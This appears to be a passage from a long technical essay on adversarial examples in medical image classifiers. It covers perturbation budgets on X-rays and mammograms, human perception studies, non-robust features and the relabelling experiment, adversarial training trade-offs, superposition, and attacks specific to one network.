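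### Does every image within the budget keep its diagnosis?

When a finding is faint, some images within the budget do not keep their diagnosis, as simple arithmetic shows. Researchers who apply the argument's first premise assume that all of them do.

Let x₁ be an X-ray with a faint nodule and x₀ the same X-ray without it, and suppose that the nodule brightens its pixels by at most c:

$$\|x_1-x_0\|_\infty=c$$

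If c ≤ ε, erasing the nodule is a perturbation within the budget. This changes the correct answer, so a classifier that kept its answer would be wrong. If c lies between ε and 2ε, the image halfway between x₁ and x₀ is within the budget of both. A classifier that was right about both X-rays and never changed its answer within the budget would have to label the halfway image both diseased and healthy. This conflict affects any finding that stands out by eight grey levels or fewer when ε = 4/255, and the limit is ten grey levels for the ε of 0.02 that Finlayson and colleagues used on pneumothorax. The finding's area doesn't matter, because the budget limits each pixel separately.

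A change can also be small by another measure of pixel difference and still alter an image's meaning. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) gives an example where changing one pixel turns a handwritten-style 6 into a 5 for human readers. The change is less than 1% of the image when measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. The example doesn't apply to a per-pixel budget of 4/255, because that one pixel changes by much more than the budget allows.

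Resolution makes the problem worse, because shrinking an image makes small findings fainter. Suppose a mammogram 2,240 pixels wide contains a microcalcification that measures 3 × 3 pixels and is 40 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Shrinking the image to 224 pixels wide averages each 10 × 10 block into one pixel. If the speck falls inside a single block, that pixel is only 9 × 40 / 100 = 3.6 levels brighter. A radiologist could easily see the speck in the original, but a perturbation budget of 4/255, or 4 grey levels, is enough to remove it from the shrunken version. Whether a radiologist would say the diagnosis has changed therefore depends on which version they see.

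Whether a change is visible also depends on the display. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, note that some well-known perturbations are too small to change any pixel as a monitor shows it. With CT scans, the display can instead make a small change obvious. CT values, in Hounsfield units, measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, and they cover a far wider range than a screen can show at once. Radiologists therefore pick a narrower range, called a window, and spread it over the available greys. *Human visual perception-based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings* gives a typical window for the abdomen as 200 units wide, and in its experiment radiologists also set their own for each of 80 patients with liver tumours. Suppose a classifier takes in a range of 2,000 units, scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation budget of 4/255 is then about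 31 units, or about 40 grey levels in the 200-unit window, which would be plain to see.

The changes that PGD makes usually look like faint noise over the whole picture, not like an erased lesion. So the premise can hold for a particular altered X-ray even though it doesn't hold for every change the budget allows. To rely on the premise, a researcher has to show the altered X-ray to a qualified reader, at the resolution and display settings the reader would use at work.

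### What people see in adversarial images

Several groups have shown adversarial images to people, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. Zhou and Firestone recruited about 1,800 people online and asked them to guess how a machine had labelled pictures, telling them that some of its labels were surprising. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 synthetic patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

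Participants still tended to agree with the network in harder versions of the task. When the alternative was the network's second choice, 91% of participants agreed with its first choice more often than chance. When they were asked "What is this?" and could pick any of the 48 labels, 90% agreed with the network more often than chance. Two experiments used altered images that were still easy to recognize. In one, participants saw handwritten digits that the network had misread and had to say which digit, other than the true one, it had chosen; 89% beat chance. In the other, which used photographs with a small patch of altered pixels in one corner, 87% beat chance.

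*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this agreement between people and the network means. It reports that agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images. In five further experiments that controlled the choice of images and the wrong answers on offer, agreement fell close to chance. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so a person can guess the network's label from colour alone. The paper also notes that nearly all of the altered pixels in Zhou and Firestone's pictures were easy to see. It expresses doubt that anyone could guess the label when the perturbation is a minute change to every pixel, which is the kind PGD makes.

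*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested subtler changes and found that people who saw images only briefly made more mistakes on adversarial images than on the originals. The researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which preserves its strength and texture but breaks its match with the picture, and concluded that the match itself affected people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with 38 people and changes of up to 32 grey levels. Errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. The researchers acknowledge that changes this large might simply hide important parts of the picture.

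Their later experiments avoided this problem by using smaller changes and giving people as long as they liked. In one of them, 389 participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side. One copy had been perturbed to make a group of networks more likely to classify it as, say, a cat, and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a truck, though the photograph showed neither. In some blocks of trials, participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Because the pair stayed the same while the question changed, a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy couldn't explain the answers.

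People leaned toward the copy that the networks predicted. With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, they chose it on 52% of trials, and the effect grew with the budget. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. But when people had to name what was in an altered photograph, they made few mistakes even at 16/255.

So changes of this size are not strictly invisible, since they influence people who can't say what has changed. The premise requires that they don't change the correct answer, and they don't, at least for photographs of everyday objects. This may not hold for medical images, and we can't determine whether it does from everyday photographs. A photograph of a dog contains overwhelming evidence of a dog, but a radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow is a nodule may be close to undecided, so a slight influence could matter.

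The best-known study of radiologists doesn't settle when an image feature counts as irrelevant either, because it tested whether they could spot altered images. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered images changed a breast cancer classifier's answer in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right. Removing cancer changed the answer in 95.5% of cases, and inserting it did so in 65.5%. Five breast radiologists, whose experience ranged from less than one year to 14 years, then judged whether mammograms were real or fake, before and after studying 100 examples of real and altered pairs. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

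The radiologists didn't give a diagnosis, so we can't compare their reading of an altered mammogram with the classifier's. And if a generator has convincingly removed a tumour, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the picture, even though it is wrong about the patient. These images are more like forgeries than the usual adversarial examples, and we can learn little from them about whether the classifier used the wrong features. But they show that an edited mammogram can look authentic to a specialist, so a natural appearance doesn't guarantee that the diagnostic content is intact.

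### Buckner's argument about artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that it isn't in itself a mistake for a classifier to rely on something no doctor can see. He starts from the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that some of the patterns behind adversarial examples, called non-robust features, also predict the labels of ordinary images. These features therefore can't be mere noise in the training set, but they may be artefacts rather than properties of the objects in the picture.

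An artefact, in his sense, is a product of the way an instrument or a program processes its input. For example, a viewer can tell from a lens flare where the light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the source. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of finitely many smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump and overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about the signal's height, so whether to use it depends on which of the two a person wants to know.

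Buckner also allows that some features may be real even though humans can't perceive them. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A scientist who dismissed those contrasts as artefacts would misunderstand the birds' courtship. Buckner suggests three ways to distinguish real features from artefacts: trace what in the network's design produces the feature, check whether very different methods also find it, and see whether intervening on it changes anything else. He doesn't recommend trusting such features until that is settled.

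An obvious objection is that such features are too easily disturbed for medical use. If a pattern depends on both the tissue and the scanner, a software update could change it even though the patient hasn't changed. Doctors can spot a misplaced drain or a badly exposed film and discount it, but they can't do that with a pattern they can't see. This seems to me a good reason to demand more evidence for an invisible feature than for a visible one.

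A pattern that a worst-case search can reverse may still withstand the changes that hospitals actually encounter, so failing such a search isn't a reason to reject every invisible feature. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* simulated chest X-rays taken with less radiation, which are noisier, and found that a model's predictions moved by only 0.002 to 0.015 on average across groups defined by sex and view. For a candidate such as the retinal pattern, Buckner's intervention would be the more telling test, because it checks whether the pattern fades when treatment lowers the patient's blood pressure.

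## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The non-robust features in Buckner's argument come from the 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who defined them formally and devised an experiment to test whether ordinary photographs contain them. Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiment on medical images in April 2026 and found non-robust features in all five tasks they tried.

### Defining a non-robust feature

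The definitions assume two classes, such as diseased and healthy, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is any calculation that turns an image x into a single number φ(x), such as the brightness of a region. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it averages 0 over all images and has a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[y\cdot\varphi(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

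𝒟 is the population that the images and labels come from, 𝔼 is the average over that population, and ρ is some number above zero. The product y·φ(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

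Δ(x) is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" means that the most harmful one is used for each image separately. The number γ, also above zero, is the correlation that remains under these perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ set to zero. The worst perturbations therefore turn the average negative, and the feature points to the wrong class.

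Suppose that diseased and healthy X-rays differ in two ways. One region averages 20 grey levels above the midpoint in diseased patients and 20 below it in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. The rest of the image contains a faint checkerboard pattern whose strength averages +1 grey level in diseased patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. After rescaling, both features score 0.89 on the first formula. A budget of four grey levels can reduce the region's 20 to 16, giving a score of 0.72 on the second formula, so the region is a robust feature. The same budget can take the checkerboard from +1 to −3, giving a score of −2.7.

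Ordinary training favours the checkerboard. If the two features vary independently and follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The region's weight is 20/100 = 0.2 and the checkerboard's is 1/0.25 = 4. The checkerboard gets the larger weight because it varies so little between patients, but that weight also magnifies any change an attacker makes to the checkerboard.

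| Features used | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy after the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| Region and checkerboard | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which runs an attack such as PGD on the training images and trains the network on the altered images. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a bell-curve problem of this type and showed that adversarial training has the same effect as overstating the variances, so features like the checkerboard lose most of their weight. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result for a neural network on simplified data, in which robust features are sparse and non-robust ones are dense. On this data, ordinary training mainly learned the non-robust features, and adversarial training suppressed them.

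Neither formula includes a term for human eyesight. People probably can't see a pattern that a change of four grey levels can reverse, but this is an inference and it sometimes fails. A faint nodule that stands out by three grey levels is a non-robust feature under this definition, although radiologists look for nodules. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that the definition covers a robust feature with a large but meaningless fragile signal added to it, because the combination still correlates with the label and a small perturbation can reverse it. They argue that such combinations can't explain the result of their experiment, because a classifier could not learn anything useful from the meaningless part.

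### The relabelling experiment

The experiment creates a training set in which only the perturbations match the labels:

1. Train a classifier on normal images.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
3. Run PGD towards the new class. The search now lowers the loss for "cat" instead of raising the loss for "dog".
4. Save the altered image with the label "cat". To a person it looks like a mislabelled dog.
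5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new classifier on the result.
6. Test the new classifier on normal images with their correct labels.

With C for the first classifier and t for the randomly chosen class, step 3 is

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L_C(x',t)$$

Dogs, ships and frogs are equally likely to be labelled "cat", so what a person can see in an image doesn't predict its label. A classifier that learned only from visible content would be right about 10% of the time in a test with ten classes. The images labelled "cat" have only a perturbation towards "cat" in common. If the new classifier recognises real cats in unaltered photographs, it must have learned something from the perturbations that is also present in those photographs.

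The perturbation may also slightly change the visible features, for example by making the dog's ears a little more like a cat's, which could explain some of the classifier's accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for only a small amount of accuracy. They also ran a second version in which the new label follows a fixed rule, so that every bird, for instance, is labeled "cat". A classifier that relied on visible content could then predict the training labels perfectly, but it would score close to zero on normal test images, where those labels are wrong.

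The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The budget limited the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.5, which comes to about 2.3 grey levels per value if the change is spread evenly. These are the 2019 results, with accuracy measured on normal test photographs:

| Training images | Labels | CIFAR-10 | Nine classes from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
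| Normal | correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed using an ordinary network | random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed using an ordinary network | fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Perturbed using an adversarially trained network | random | 25.2% | – |
| Perturbed using an adversarially trained network | fixed rule | 5.8% | – |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because the nine ImageNet classes are very uneven. Of the 203 categories that make them up, 118 are dog breeds.

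The last two rows are a control. An adversarially trained network should respond little to non-robust features, so perturbations computed on it should contain few of them. A classifier trained on those images under the fixed rule got only 5.8% of the test images right, but it matched 65.5% of the test labels when the researchers shifted them by the same rule. It had learned to recognize the visible content and give it the wrong label. The 25.2% accuracy with random labels is a rough guide to how much leakage can contribute, although accuracy had been higher earlier in training.

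These results are unlikely to be a quirk of one test set or one network. On a separately collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the classifier trained on images with random labels scored 55%, and the one trained on images labeled by the fixed rule scored 44%. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these images. This suggests that attacks carry over between separately trained networks, as they did for Finlayson and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier, because the networks learn similar non-robust features.

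Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their classifiers scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. The researchers then designed perturbations to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Classifiers trained on these scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively, so some attacks evidently use no pattern in the data.

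The 63.3% result shows that invisible patterns contain predictive information. It doesn't measure how much the original classifier relied on that information, so it is not the share of that classifier's accuracy that comes from invisible patterns. The same limit applies to the results from networks retrained on filtered X-rays to predict race.

### Five medical tasks

Mouton and colleagues used MedMNIST, a set of thumbnail-sized medical image datasets. Their five tasks covered tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each task, they trained a network on the unmodified images and kept the training images it classified correctly. They perturbed these towards random classes, using 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255, then trained a new network of the same design on the perturbed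 images. They trained both networks from scratch because pretrained weights would have brought in features learned from other data.

The new networks scored well above chance on normal test images in all five tasks. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Raising the budget to 8/255 improved the results slightly on some tasks and lowered them by more on others, but they stayed well above chance.

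PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes, so if the random label always differs from the true one, every label is reversed and the visible signs of pneumonia indicate the wrong class. If the random label can also equal the true one, about half the labels are correct and the visible signs are uninformative. In neither case would the visible signs help a classifier reach 81.62%. An adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features, scored 83.68%, only about two points more.

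The main weakness is that Mouton and colleagues shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels, which can make a visible finding faint enough for a perturbation of 4/255 to erase, as in the earlier example of the shrunken mammogram. Some of the non-robust features may therefore be ordinary signs of disease that are invisible only because the images are so small. Mouton and colleagues write that the altered images would look unchanged to a specialist, but they didn't test this with specialists.

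They also tested only one type of network, a convolutional design called WRN-16-8. They expect similar results from newer designs and from larger or three-dimensional images, but this needs testing.

### What adversarial training costs and gains

If non-robust features help with normal images, a network that avoids them should be less accurate. Mouton and colleagues tested this with a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

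$$\ell_{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^\star)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the normal image. In the second term, δ* is the worst perturbation that ten steps of PGD can find, and KL measures how far the network's probabilities move when that perturbation is added. The weight β, here 5, sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. Training this way took about ten times as much computation.

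They compared the networks on three versions of the test images: normal, attacked with AutoAttack (a strong suite of attacks), and corrupted with MedMNIST-C, which applies changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two tasks with the largest effects.

| Task | Training | Normal images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
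| PathMNIST | ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST | adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST | adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except on PneumoniaMNIST, where it did not give the best result. On corrupted OctMNIST images, the ordinary network scored 27.72%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Most of the networks trained on relabelled images also fell to just above chance on corrupted images, but the PneumoniaMNIST network still did well.

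Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' poor results on corrupted images to non-robust features. That is plausible, but besides discouraging the use of certain features, adversarial training also penalises any large response to a small change in the image. This might help with noisy or blurred images regardless of which features the network uses. The comparison also somewhat favours adversarial training because the ordinary networks were not trained on corrupted images. The researchers acknowledge that including such images in their training might narrow the gap.

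A blurred or compressed thumbnail is also a poor substitute for an image from another hospital. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of network would need to test both on its own images. The PneumoniaMNIST results show that the better choice can vary by task.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on everyday photographs. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, it reduced accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 95.25% to 90.83%, and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 70.90%. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used design, classified 76.15% correctly, and adversarially trained versions classified between 62.8% and 73.2% correctly. Larger training budgets reduced accuracy more.

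These averages combine gains and losses. Zhang and colleagues examined an adversarially trained network that scored 70.4%. It misclassified 5,002 photographs that the ordinary network got right, but correctly classified 2,140 that the ordinary network got wrong. They argue that non-robust features misled the ordinary network on those 2,140, and found that removing fine detail corrected 31.8% of its answers. However, they had selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so any change to the images could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing removed 738 photographs from the group and added 873 new ones. Many photographs in the group may be borderline cases, where almost any small change can change the network's answer.

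Making a classifier robust does not always reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training produces a fragile classifier instead, because it also uses a predictive non-robust feature. Adversarial training finds the robust classifier with no loss of accuracy.

### Are non-robust features real features?

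In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that predicting a label isn't enough to make a pattern a real feature. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to training images of one class. The pattern then predicts the class perfectly but has nothing to do with the objects in the images. They argue that a real feature should be useful for several different ways of learning, as edges and shapes are.

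They tested this with ordinary supervised learning and with three self-supervised methods, which don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures.

Li and colleagues built their training images with another procedure from the 2019 study. They started from a random picture and changed it, within a small limit, until an ordinary network's activations resembled those for a target picture, then gave it the target's label. To make images with robust features, they used an adversarially trained network and set no limit on the changes. They trained a network with each method on these images, then trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the network's activations. The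 table gives the probe's accuracy on normal test images as a fraction of the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on normal images.

| Images used for learning | Masked images | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust features | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust features | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
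| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

Non-robust features were about as useful as robust ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but much less useful for the other methods. Similarly, adversarial examples carried over well between different supervised networks, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

These results don't contradict the 2019 definition, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label. The 0.914 for supervised learning is further evidence that non-robust features meet that requirement. Li and colleagues propose a stricter standard, and it's debatable whether failing it makes a feature unreal. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it represent a faint pattern laid over an unrelated picture, because leaving out the pattern hardly affects the reconstruction. The same network might also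 fail to represent a microcalcification, which is a real feature.

The failure is also less complete than the title suggests. Li and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy for a contrastive network on normal CIFAR-10 images, so a score of 0.433 would be an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. Adversarial examples also transfer between methods to some extent. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive network through its own training objective, accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. After they simplified the objective so that the attack only pushed the activations away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

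A stronger part of the objection is that each method seems to have its own non-robust features. Another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy when it learned from images built from a contrastive network's non-robust features, but the other three methods reached only 10.1% to 18.7%. Such patterns depend on how a network learns as well as on what is in the image. Non-robust features therefore do badly on Buckner's test of whether very different methods find the same feature, and they may be closer to artefacts like his lens flare. A medical classifier could still use them to make accurate predictions, but a doctor would have less reason to think they reveal something new about the disease.

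Li and colleagues also dispute the claim that vulnerability comes from the training images alone. Ilyas and colleagues had built a CIFAR-10 training set from an adversarially trained network's features. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way classified 21.85% of images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 70.90% for an adversarially trained one. Li and colleagues measured 18.93% with a stronger attack, and found almost no resistance in self-supervised networks that learned from similar images.

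Crawford and colleagues found an even larger gap under an attack with a budget of 8/255, with 2.0% for ordinary training on the robust images and 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks on the weaker network also changed the outputs of separately trained copies, which suggests that the weaker network had gone back to using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues propose that a robust feature can be made up of many non-robust ones, so a network can learn these non-robust features even from images designed to contain only robust ones. If they are right, cleaning up the training images won't be enough to stop a classifier from relying on patterns that people can't see.

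## What a successful or failed attack shows

Premise 2 of the argument is that a classifier that used only the clinically relevant content of an X-ray would not change its answer when a perturbation left that content intact. A very simple hypothetical classifier casts doubt on this. It reads only the 10,000 pixels inside a lesion, multiplies half of the pixel values by +0.01 and the other half by −0.01, and reports disease if the sum, z, is above zero. For the lesion in one image, z is +0.5.

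If every pixel moves by 2/255 (two grey levels) in the direction that lowers the total, z changes by

$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times \tfrac{2}{255}=0.78$$

It falls to −0.28 and the answer flips. Shifts of the same size with random signs typically move z by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 = 0.008. For any classifier of this kind, the smallest budget that can flip the answer is

$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{|z|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

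where the wᵢ are the weights. Here that is 0.5/100, or 1.3 grey levels. The formula has no term for where the pixels are. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that a classifier used pixels outside the lesion, because this one never did.

A defender of the premise can reply that a classifier can use the right pixels without using the right feature. This classifier measures a fine texture, and a score of 0.5 means that the pixels with positive weights are on average only 2.6 grey levels brighter than the others, a difference no radiologist would use. If the disease produces the texture, the texture is clinically relevant, but the perturbation has reversed it, so premise 1 fails instead. Giving every pixel the same positive weight would make the classifier measure the lesion's brightness, which a radiologist might well use, but the attack would then succeed only because the lesion was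 1.3 grey levels from the threshold.

So the example shows that we can't draw a conclusion about location, but the classifier may still have used a feature that no doctor would. In a better counterexample, every input would be legitimate evidence and the correct answer would demonstrably stay the same.

### Features that share space

The activations in one layer of a network are a list of d numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in that d-dimensional space. Only d directions can all be perpendicular to one another. A network that represents more features than that has to let some overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. It works because only a few features are usually present at once. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the reading for feature j is

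$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from the other features.

For example, suppose a network represents the edge of a collapsed lung with strength 1, and 400 other features each overlap with the edge's direction by 0.05. An ordinary X-ray might contain five of them at strength 1, so the interference is at most 0.25. An attacker who can shift all 400 by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the reading, creates interference of 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2. The reading falls from 1 to −1, although the lung edge is still in the image and the network still represents it.

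Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task to test this mechanism. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one for each class, and every number is evidence for its block's class. The correct answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and uses them to compute scores for k classes, where m is smaller than k. The networks were more than 95% accurate.

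For this network, the researchers proved which perturbation of a given overall size (the square root of the summed squared changes) does most to raise class k above class j:

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The best attack changes each input number in proportion to its alignment with the difference between wⱼ and wₖ. When directions overlap, this attack also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to these two.

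The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. This match is less impressive than it looks because PGD follows the gradient, and in a network without non-linear steps, the gradient of the difference between two scores is the formula itself.

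The controls are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget the researchers tried. Adding classes without adding dimensions steadily lowered accuracy under attack.

Superposition can also explain why attacks carry over between networks. When the input numbers were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. Correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

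This is a clearer counterexample than the lesion case because the task contains no shortcut and the correct answer can be checked with a formula. The attack reveals a real dependence, since interference lets evidence for a third class affect the comparison between two others. But this dependence comes from the model's limited capacity and has little effect on ordinary inputs.

The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, and compressed their activations just before the final scores. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for ship and lowered the one for horse, as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual effects on uninvolved classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the ten classes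 shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. The most compressed networks also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%.

Compression can also occur without being imposed directly. A stronger penalty on large weights cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A chest X-ray network with 14 outputs has far more than 14 dimensions in its last layer, so interference there would have to come from this kind of compression or from crowding in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

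Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to represent more of them, which generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

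Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet-18, an ordinary photograph classifier, so they tested only whether robust training reduces it. As a proxy, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features. It reconstructed the activations of more robustly trained networks better. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of a reason for this other than reduced superposition, but activations that carried less information might also be easier to reconstruct.

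Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robust networks represent less, discarding the non-robust features. In the same kind of toy network, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

That would join the two explanations, but the experiment's design makes the result easy to get. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so a weak feature counts about 900 times less than a strong one under the squared-error loss. The perturbation budget was also at least four times the largest value a weak feature could take. And the network only reconstructs its input, so these features don't predict any label, though predicting a label is half the definition of a non-robust feature.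 Elimadi acknowledges that the setting is far from real classification.

### Attacks that use no pattern in the data

Some attacks exploit a quirk of one trained network. Crawford and colleagues call the resulting images adversarial bugs, which they define as adversarial examples that neither add nor remove any feature of the data. In the relabelling experiment, networks learned almost nothing from perturbations designed to fool only one network. These perturbations are also easily disrupted. When the researchers applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, 85.7% of the altered images returned to their correct label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time.

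To tell the two kinds apart, Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and average their outputs, written f̃. They then measure how far the attack moves this average:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and ρ is its average value for pairs of normal images from the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had changed class. A value near 0 means that the attack affected only the network it targeted.

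The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Perturbation budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
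| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs account for most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budget but almost none at larger ones. Sharpness-aware training removed many of these bugs but did not make the network's features harder to manipulate. The average change needed was 0.013 per pixel with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

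Low agreement between separately trained copies is good evidence that an attack shows nothing about what the classifier learned from its training images. High agreement is harder to interpret. Crawford and colleagues treat it as a sign that the attack used a feature of the data, but in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, up to 98% of attacks transferred because the networks shared the same interference. The measure is also only reliable if the copies have similar decision boundaries, which Crawford and colleagues expect not to be true for some designs and datasets. They also think bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

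The pneumothorax attack by Finlayson and colleagues changed each pixel by at most about 5/255 of its range, and it worked almost as well with perturbations computed on a separately trained network. The attack therefore probably does not rely on bugs specific to one network.

### An early explanation of fragile medical models

Medical image classifiers seemed unusually easy to fool when Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, projected gradient descent (PGD) cut accuracy to zero on the first two and to 0.43% on the third. They contrasted this with everyday photographs, where attacks often needed more than 8/255.

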